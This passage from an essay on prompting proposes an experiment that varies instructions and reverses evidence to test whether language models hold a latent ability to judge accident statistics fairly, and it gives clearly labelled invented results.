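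The researchers told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They were about as biased as students who received no such instruction. The bias largely disappeared among students who had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

"Consider the opposite" tells people to carry out a reversal test in their heads, while "be unbiased" only states a goal that most people presumably think they already meet. The students could evidently judge a study on its merits, since one sentence was enough to get them to do it. By the definition used here, they had a latent capability that "consider the opposite" brought out and "be unbiased" didn't.

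"Weigh the evidence for and against" is probably closer to "be unbiased". It mentions both sides but includes no way to check whether one is being judged less strictly. If models resemble people in this respect, the council would do better to write "ask whether you would say the same if accidents elsewhere had risen".

Whether models resemble people is uncertain. Schoenegger and colleagues tried a related technique that asked the model to imagine that the event had happened, then that it hadn't, and to explain each outcome. The Brier score improved by 0.008, which could easily be chance. But those models weren't given any studies to judge unfairly, so the technique had little to correct. Zhang and Li's agents would be a better test because they had data to misjudge.

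### An experiment that varies the instruction and the evidence

None of these experiments both changed the instruction and reversed the evidence. An experiment that did could distinguish between most of the explanations. The following design and its numbers are hypothetical.

The tester writes many cases like the council's. In each one, somebody makes a change at one site, and the prompt gives the number of accidents before and after, the trend at similar sites, and a survey. The question is always "Do these figures suggest that the change reduced accidents?" and the model can answer "yes", "no" or "the figures can't settle it". Each case comes in three versions.

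| Version | Accidents at similar sites | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Fell by a quarter, the same as here | No |
| Withdrawn | Not given | The figures can't settle it |
| Reversed | Rose by a quarter | Yes |

In half the cases the intact answer is "yes" and the reversed answer is "no", so favoring one answer gives a model no advantage.

Every version then appears once with the names shown and once with them hidden. With names, the town has replaced a crossroads with a roundabout, and a model's training data may have included the claim that roundabouts prevent accidents. Without names, site 1 received change K, and events of type Q fell from 40 to 30. The model is asked only what the figures suggest and is told that auditors have checked them, so it has no good reason to overrule them from memory.

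Finally, the tester uses four instructions:

- **None:** only the case and the question.
- **Placebo:** "Write clearly and check your spelling before you answer."
- **Weigh:** "Weigh the evidence for and against before you answer."
- **Procedure:** "Work out the change here and at similar sites, and compare them. If the figures for similar sites are missing, say that the question can't be settled. Give little weight to how safe people feel."

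A case counts as correct only if the model answers all three versions correctly, a strict form of evidence-grounded accuracy. Random guessing would score about 4% (1 in 27), and always giving the cautious answer would score zero.

The next table shows the pattern of scores that would point to each explanation. All the percentages are invented.

| State of the capability | Names | None | Placebo | Weigh | Procedure |
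|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Shown | 5% | 6% | 6% | 60% |
| | Hidden | 5% | 5% | 6% | 62% |
| Latent | Shown | 15% | 16% | 65% | 72% |
| | Hidden | 17% | 18% | 66% | 73% |
| Already used | Shown | 75% | 75% | 76% | 77% |
| | Hidden | 76% | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| Overridden by prior knowledge | Shown | 20% | 21% | 24% | 30% |
| | Hidden | 75% | 76% | 76% | 78% |

The effect of asking the model to weigh the evidence is the model's score with that instruction minus its score with the placebo. In the latent case with names shown, this is 65 − 16 = 49 points. The effect of prior knowledge is the model's score with names hidden minus its score with names shown, both with no instruction. In the last case, this is 75 − 20 = 55 points.

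"Absent" is the hardest verdict to support. The scores in those two rows show that the model can carry out a procedure when the prompt supplies one, and that it didn't find one itself when given this particular request, though it might have with another wording. If the model also failed with the full procedure, it would probably be missing one of the simpler skills involved, such as comparing percentages.

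Real results would probably be less tidy. If the placebo helped as much as the request to weigh the evidence, the gain might come from longer replies or from any instruction at all. A placebo that looks meaningless to a reader may also still affect the model, since "Think duck duck goose" shows that training can attach an effect to almost any phrase. The full procedure is much longer than the other instructions, so it needs its own, longer placebo. The tester would also have to read the model's reasoning as well as its replies to see whether it followed each instruction.

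The experiment would also have to be large. With 200 reactions, Kuroki and colleagues could measure a change in accuracy to within about 8 points either way. This margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so reducing it to 2 points would take 16 times as many, or about 3,200. Each case needs 24 prompts (four instructions, three versions of the data, and names shown or hidden), so each model would have to give 76,800 short answers.
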